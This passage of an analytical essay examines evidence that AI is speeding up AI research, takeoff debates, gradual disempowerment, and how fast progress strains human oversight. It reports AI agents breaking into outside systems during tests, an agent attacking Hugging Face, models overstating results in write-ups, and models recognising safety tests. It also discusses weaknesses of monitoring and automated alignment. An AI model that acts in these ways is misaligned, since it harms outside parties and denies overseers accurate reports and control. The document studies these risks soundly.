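Researchers also read, think, and wait for results, so eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original work on time horizons, argues that the gain is still large. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried. Under the formula for σ = 1, if coding counts for half of a researcher's output, eight times as much code multiplies that output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding counts for a third, output doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption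 about quality is easy to doubt because agents can produce long-winded code with almost no effort.

None of these figures measures how much faster models improve. OpenAI itself says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage numbers. Researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more compute. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

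Success on separate tasks is also weak evidence that an agent can complete a whole project. If an agent has a 46% chance of succeeding at each task and the outcomes are independent, it will succeed at five in a row about 2% of the time. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so people were still connecting the tasks and deciding which ones were worth doing.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided among uses, and how much of the research budget goes to machines instead of people. No single measure would be enough, but together they would show whether AI was replacing research labour or just producing more material for people to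 read.

### What outside tests have found

METR's time horizons are the best-known outside evidence. The original tasks had become too easy to measure the best models, so for the November update Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer. If the 27-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in about September 2027 and a working year about a year later. That projection covers tasks with checkable answers, so even a very long horizon would not show that AI could direct a research programme.

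METR therefore also tested judgement, as Newsroom America reports. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's own researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with its researchers' own and got more encouraging results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The results may differ because choosing what to do next in an existing project is easier than thinking of a worthwhile project.

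Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. Any test of this kind has the same problem once the answer gets into the training data.

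In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the judges had already formed views of how to answer them. Still, in both this test and Epoch's, the agents could run experiments but did not get good research out of them.

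These results show limits to how far AI can improve itself without people, but they don't show that the feedback is weak. A model that cannot invent a method can still help people test ten methods in the time three used to take. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones that failed.

### Inside Anthropic

Only a company's overall pace of progress can show the combined effect of all this help. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

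The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the acceleration is rounded to a doubling, an 80% share on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

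If that speed-up were permanent and had already reached its full size, the formula behind the table would give a feedback strength of 0.41, far below 1. But a speed-up takes time to build, so if the pace at Anthropic is still rising, the feedback could be considerably stronger.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, readers cannot see the analysis behind that finding.

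### The sceptical reading

Ramez Naam asked the sceptics' question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* METR's data do not rule out such scepticism. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for an acceleration.

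A single jump, such as the one Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, could also look like an acceleration for some time. A company that adopts such a method once and then improves steadily will stay ahead of its old pace for years without any feedback. Such a jump may explain part of Anthropic's step up in late 2025, since METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed.

The scores may also mean less than they seem to, because they come from well-specified tasks and the best models are approaching perfect scores. In Naam's earlier comparison, benchmarks implied far longer time horizons than companies' internal data did, which is a reason to expect smaller gains in ordinary research.

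Nobody has shown an explosion, as the sceptics say, but they have a harder time explaining why progress at Anthropic has sped up. The evidence for the speed-up comes partly from unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that a reader who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

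### The case that the acceleration is already dramatic

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reads the same evidence very differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its safety policy. The policy requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

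In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from a private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which rounds to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

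Anthropic's threshold is about speed, while Cunningham and colleagues' is about whether the acceleration would continue without more chips or people. In the table, feedback of 0.5 would be enough to double the pace, so Anthropic could have crossed its own threshold while only halfway to the other. Cotra's claim that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, which one year of data from one company can hardly show.

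### Forecasts

METR's finding surprised even close observers such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. Soon afterwards, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 put Anthropic five months ahead of "AI 2027", their group's 2025 scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They mean, roughly, AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it, even if the company could hire the best people in the world. In August, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

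Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated in May 2026 a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view.

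The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These people are forecasting different events, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. Clark could be right that an AI will build its successor in 2028 even if no explosion follows, because the successor might be only slightly better and take just as long to build. They do disagree about how much of the world's other work AI could do once it could do AI research. AI's results in mathematics are weak evidence on that point, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

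Recent forecasts also changed a lot in response to little new data. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests) gave 8%. Those numbers look low now, but forecasters in November 2026 may be overreacting to one striking report. Lifland and colleagues wanted to publish quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

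### What would show that the threshold has been crossed

The decisive evidence would be progress that keeps accelerating while a company's chips and human staff stay constant. Companies keep adding both, so someone would have to subtract the effect of those additions. That requires figures that Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and running AI agents. In September they found almost no data on what companies spend on running agents. OpenAI's November figures fill part of that gap, but they are based on list prices for agent use, which may differ from the company's actual costs.

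A company could also run an experiment, giving similar research teams the same compute but randomly assigning them models 4.5 index points apart. If the teams with the better model made at least twice as much progress, the gain per point would be above 15%. This would meet the condition for *r* = 1, and a company that knew its own *r* could adjust the target. Randomised trials with human researchers are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour and experimental compute. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

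One good result could be a temporary spurt, so the gain would have to hold over several generations of models. Teams would also have to measure it by improvements in training methods rather than by lines of code. Even with full automation, progress could slow down if *r* were below 1.

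## Whether gradual progress is controllable and fast progress is not

If the feedback stays below the threshold, AI will keep improving without an intelligence explosion. It is not clear that people would then stay in control, or that they would lose control if progress took off, partly because "control" can mean several things.

### Pace, behaviour and power

People may want to control the pace of AI development, the behaviour of AI systems, or who holds the power those systems bring. Control over one doesn't guarantee control over the others. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI briefly lost control of an agent's behaviour, but it could still have slowed its research at any time. AI soldiers that obeyed every order would behave as their commander wanted, but they would remove a check on the commander's power, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

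Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would bring many disruptive developments even if every AI system were aligned. It rejects the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that humanity will permanently lose power if developers fail to align AI, and that AI will solve everything else if they succeed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expresses a similar worry about power in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions may lack the maturity to use it.

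Speed is a separate matter from all three. The table gives an example of each combination of speed and control.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Self-driving cars | Governments that live on oil revenue |
| Rapid change | AlphaZero | The Flash Crash of 2010 |

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much they could learn from real roads at each stage. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself, but its developers could have switched it off at any moment. Citizens can gradually lose influence over their government when large oil revenues make it less dependent on taxing them.

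In the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Machines still trade just as fast between halts, so control depended less on the speed of trading than on having a safeguard that could act as quickly. None of these examples involves a system more capable than people at everything, so they show only that speed alone doesn't determine whether a process can be controlled.

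### How fast a "slow" takeoff would be

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. But AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that people rarely make clear what would count as a takeoff.

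The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. A government elected at the start of Christiano's "slow" takeoff would face an economy twice as large by the end of a four-year term, and growth would then get even faster. Bostrom would probably call this takeoff moderate.

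Christiano explains in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will have radically transformed the world before very powerful ones exist. That would give people plenty of warning. But if very powerful AI arrives soon, there is little time for weaker systems to transform the world first. If world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. Anyone who expects AI to double the economy in a single year before 2030 is therefore either forecasting a fast takeoff or expecting extraordinary growth to begin almost at once.

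Economic output is also an imperfect warning sign. An AI that became far more capable inside one company would barely affect output until the company used it more widely, and people could lose control of it before then.

Even a takeoff with years of warning has a drawback for control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that a slow takeoff would give people time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to get governments' support. But the outcome would depend on competition among many companies and countries, with "no real locus of control". A fast takeoff would give little warning, but far fewer people would need to act.

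### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would pull ahead

The number of people who would have to act depends on whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.

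Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let a small project build an AI that improved itself. That AI could go from unimportant to more powerful than everyone else combined within weeks or even hours. Other projects would not catch up, because the decisive work would happen inside the AI.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to make better tools and plans to grow in secret until it can take over much of the economy. He suggested that investors should be sceptical, because the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had pursued a similar plan in the 1960s, and his team invented the computer mouse but did not come to dominate any industry. Hanson thought a machine's abilities would come from a huge number of modest innovations, which firms would sell, copy and combine, so no single firm would get far ahead.

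The two men disagreed more about how concentrated the gains would be than about how fast they would come. Hanson thought that machines able to do human work could make the world economy double in months, which is very fast even by Christiano's standards, but he expected the gains to spread.

If Yudkowsky is right, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals of one system, which its developers would have to get right the first time. They could prevent disaster by not building it. If Hanson is right, no single mistake is likely to be fatal, because rival systems, laws and markets would limit what any one AI could do. But persuading one developer to stop would not halt the process.

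Later events have not fully supported either Yudkowsky or Hanson. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, notes that computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied. A small project could hardly overtake companies that spend billions on data centres. Gains have also spread, since freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. But only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, so the market is more concentrated than the one Hanson described.

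A lead of a few months would also matter more if progress accelerated. If progress were eight times as fast, a six-month lead would equal four years of progress at the old pace. Gains spread more slowly when companies keep their best models to themselves. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios reported in November that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some internal models could ever be safely released. If those models help to build their successors, the leading companies could pull away from everyone else while staying close to one another.

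### The case that people will have time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual, controllable change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both had large effects. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if its abilities improve very quickly.

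Electricity is their main precedent. Factories gained little from electric power for almost forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and change how they trained and managed workers. Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

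Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most systems still relied on decades-old statistical methods. This caution seems justified. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on what doctors already knew.

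Narayanan and Kapoor think gradual progress makes AI controllable. They hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so regulators, employers and users have many chances to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that self-improvement would not change this, because an AI cannot remove limits such as safety rules and slow institutions by redesigning itself. They also think people can control AI systems without first aligning them.

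By 2026 the economic half of their argument had held up well. In May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. Those figures come from the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. The survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite also supports the economic argument.

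Inside AI companies, however, adoption has been very fast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research without waiting for customers, factories or regulators. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's account and the "AI 2027" scenario, in which a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence from the wider economy, while "AI 2027" fits the evidence from the companies building AI.

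Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a business to do harm. In October 2026, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The agent that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested, so some harm can come from development itself.

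Narayanan and Kapoor have taken some of this into account. When Google announced in May that a team of agents had written an operating system for $916, they criticised the company in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, for withholding the code and the very long instructions. But they accepted the result as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone for very long periods. They had already acknowledged, in a footnote to their guide, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument therefore gives good reason to expect hospitals and factories to change slowly, but much less reason to expect control over AI that improves mainly inside a few companies.

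### How people could lose control slowly

Time to adapt helps only if people use it to keep their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might not do so, even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no system tries to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, through voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly, though less visibly, because they need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies produce what ordinary people want largely because those people earn money by working. If AI did most of the work, people would lose that influence without anyone having decided to take it away.

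The same could happen to governments. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by machines would lose much of that reason. People could still vote, but the government would have less to fear from them if it ignored the result.

Culture also currently depends on people, because ideas that destroy the communities holding them tend to die out. AI can spread ideas without that limit. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an unstable, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies can now reproduce the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the behaviour survived partly because machines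 reproduce it easily.

Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions over to AI. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind its rivals. Young people may also stop learning the skills for work they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to return that work to people later.

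Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, for example, people would come to depend on the government for their living just as it stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people could be richer than today but have little say in what the economy does or where society is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something closer to relative disempowerment. Castro quotes him as worrying that within five to twenty years no one will understand finance, politics or science any longer, although "there are still clouds and trees and cats".

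*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and spread across many systems, with no single decisive event. An off switch would therefore help little, since each system might be doing what its owner wanted.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that this argument assumes technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. People may resist long before they lose the means to do so. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, so some resistance has already begun. But opposing a local data centre is different from protecting the value of human labour, and a country that restricted AI would still face competition from others.

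Another reply is that influence does not depend only on being needed. Retired people contribute little labour, but they vote, own property and have considerable power over governments. Norway receives enormous oil revenues and remains one of the most democratic countries. It already had strong institutions when it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a society has before it gets such wealth matter a great deal. But neither example shows what would happen if almost nobody were needed, because retired people live among workers whom the government needs, and Norway also taxes its citizens' wages.

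If everyone had an aligned and very capable AI adviser, people might also find it easier to notice a slow loss of influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that following each person's instructions does not solve a problem of competition. Each company's adviser could correctly say that the company would benefit from replacing its staff, even though everyone would be better off if no company did so. Their reply weakens the argument but does not refute it, because people have sometimes solved such problems through laws and treaties, and better advice might help them agree on new ones.

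Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most direct challenge, because they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They think firms will pay for supervision because unreliable AI is costly, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate it. Both could be right about different industries. A hospital that may have to pay for a fatal mistake has good reason to keep people in charge, while a company whose products slowly make its customers lonelier or less informed pays little for the harm.

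Employment figures from 2026 show no sign that AI has begun to displace workers on a large scale. But they can't refute a prediction about what happens once AI can do nearly all work, and wages could rise for years before they fell. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions it makes, which would give earlier warning than unemployment figures.

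### Giving up control by choice

People could also hand over control deliberately because they expected AI to decide better. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. He said the consensus was based on a belief that this was inevitable, not that it was good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a leading AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule but could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and preferred it to everyone dying.

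The dispute became public on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

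Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the subject.

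His denial is compatible with most of those remarks, which concern particular kinds of decision. A passage in a 2024 essay is the hardest to classify. It describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei presented this as one possibility and wrote that the AI's judgement could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, but what some of his colleagues believe is only weak evidence of what he believes.

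Other companies' leaders took positions that sound like his. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said people should not accept one. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, went beyond slogans by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but it also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the companies reject a handover but have no stable alternative except not building superintelligence at all.

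Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but control depends more on whether people can reverse a decision to delegate. A city that lets AI drive its buses can rehire human drivers if the AI performs badly. This gets harder once no one has learned to drive for twenty years, and harder still if the city also relies on AI to judge whether the buses are safe. In this way, many separate decisions to delegate a task, each sensible and reversible at the time, could add up to a handover that no one chose.

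## How fast progress weakens human oversight

To keep its decisions reversible, a company has to notice when one of its AI systems goes wrong. Oversight means checking what the systems do and acting on what people find, which takes time and skilled staff. Faster progress leaves less time and fewer skilled people for each new system.

### Less time to react

If AI research runs at ten times its former pace, the field makes about two and a half years' worth of progress during a 90-day safety review. The reviewers' verdict would then apply to a system several generations old.

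A milder version of this problem already exists. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed the models the company had on July 15. METR published its review of the section on automated research 113 days later. If progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, then in those 113 days the company made as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months.

Accidents can stay hidden for longer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when the model involved was already out of date. If progress were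 ten times faster, a seven-month delay would cover what would have been almost six years of progress at the old pace.

Companies can shorten some delays by starting reviews before a model is finished or by giving reviewers AI tools. Other delays are harder to shorten. Testing how a system behaves over three weeks of work takes three weeks, and a government that consults the public has to give people time to respond.

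### More output than people can read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimated how much automated research people would have to check:

| | AI researchers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed of each | 1,000 tokens a second | 250 words a minute |
| Working time | Continuous | 40 hours a week |
| Daily total | About 1 trillion tokens | About 100 million words |

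If one word counts as one token, the reviewers could read about one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of AI researchers grew with the world's AI computing capacity, by a factor of 3.3 a year, that share would fall to about a millionth within four years. Lermen leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would shrink it further.

The estimate makes some generous assumptions. The speed comes from a record that the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in 2025, and there would have to be enough chips to keep all 10,000 researchers busy. Even at a tenth of that speed, though, the researchers would write a thousand times more than the reviewers could read.

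Human overseers may not need to read every transcript. If 1% of transcripts contain some fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty transcript, however many there are overall. Sampling therefore works well for common faults, but for a fault that occurs once in a million transcripts, the same chance requires a sample of about three million.

Anthropic's search for its incidents suggests that serious faults may be rare. A quick AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents but missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. After finding the fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person reading 100 transcripts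 a day would need about 400 working years to read the flagged ones alone.

AI can evidently make the volume of material manageable when people know what to look for, such as the recognisable traces left by internet access. A mistaken conclusion in a research report may leave no such traces. Lermen adds that people stop double-checking a process once its first few results turn out to be correct, a pattern that psychologists have documented in other kinds of automation. Many automated monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, and they would lose much of their value if AI researchers, seeking efficiency, adopted designs that do not reason in words.

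### Bigger steps between models

AI models have recently gained about 15 points a year on Epoch's capability index. At that pace, a company that releases a model every two months improves its score by about 2.5 points with each release. At ten times that pace, each model would score about 25 points above the last, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-4o and o3.

Small steps between model generations matter because a failure often appears in a mild form first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures are too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, but could become dangerous in more capable models. They suggest training a model to forecast each generation's failures from information about earlier generations. Larger steps would give that model fewer examples to learn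 from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

A company could keep the steps small by testing ten times as many intermediate models, but each would then get a tenth of the testing time. Testers are already struggling to keep up. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, partly from information Anthropic supplied, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

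### Flaws that pass from one system to the next

If AI systems do most of the research, they will also do much of the checking of their successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain. People establish that the first system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. That system then helps to show the same of the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

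In a long series of approvals, each one has to be very reliable. If each approval has a 95% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%.

Adding checks helps only if they miss different flaws. Three independent checks that each miss one flaw in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If all three tend to miss the same flaws, they could still miss as many as one in ten. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more alike than those of human researchers. A company could then collect many results that seem independent but all depend on the same mistake, and its overall assessment could be far too confident even if no individual result were wrong.

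*Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues that shows such a blind spot. They gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines. From each model they then built an "activation oracle", a tool that answers questions about a neural network's internal activity. Each oracle under-detected the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other fixation. Twenty further models, each trained to keep a secret word, showed the same pattern.

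The researchers had planted these harmless quirks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a dangerous flaw would escape notice. It does suggest that building the checking tool from a different model would help, but only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same text and may give them some of the same blind spots.

### Why safety research may fall behind

Lermen argues that automation will speed up research on AI capabilities much more than research on AI safety, because capability is easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% in early 2026. An automated researcher can try a change, check the score and try again, but safety involves traits such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, which are hard even to define.

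A good safety score is also harder to interpret than a good mathematics score. A model can't score well in mathematics without being able to do it, but it may behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use if it recognises the test. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, while measurements of its internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test in 29% of them.

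Bowkis and colleagues add that most sciences recover from bad judgement by trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and experiments eventually forced them to give it up. Safety researchers can't rely on this, because they might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

Suppose automation makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. In one year, safety researchers would make three years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the systems they study would advance by ten years' worth. Nobody has measured the real ratio. The gap may be smaller than Lermen expects, because some capability research is hard to score too, and AI has so far done poorly at inventing new training methods.

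### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI can also speed up safety work. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

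The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen and carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

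Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But automation makes many quick, inexpensive attempts possible, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated behavioural test, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for the plan to have each system help align the next. However, the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, and a 25-point gap would be a much harder test.

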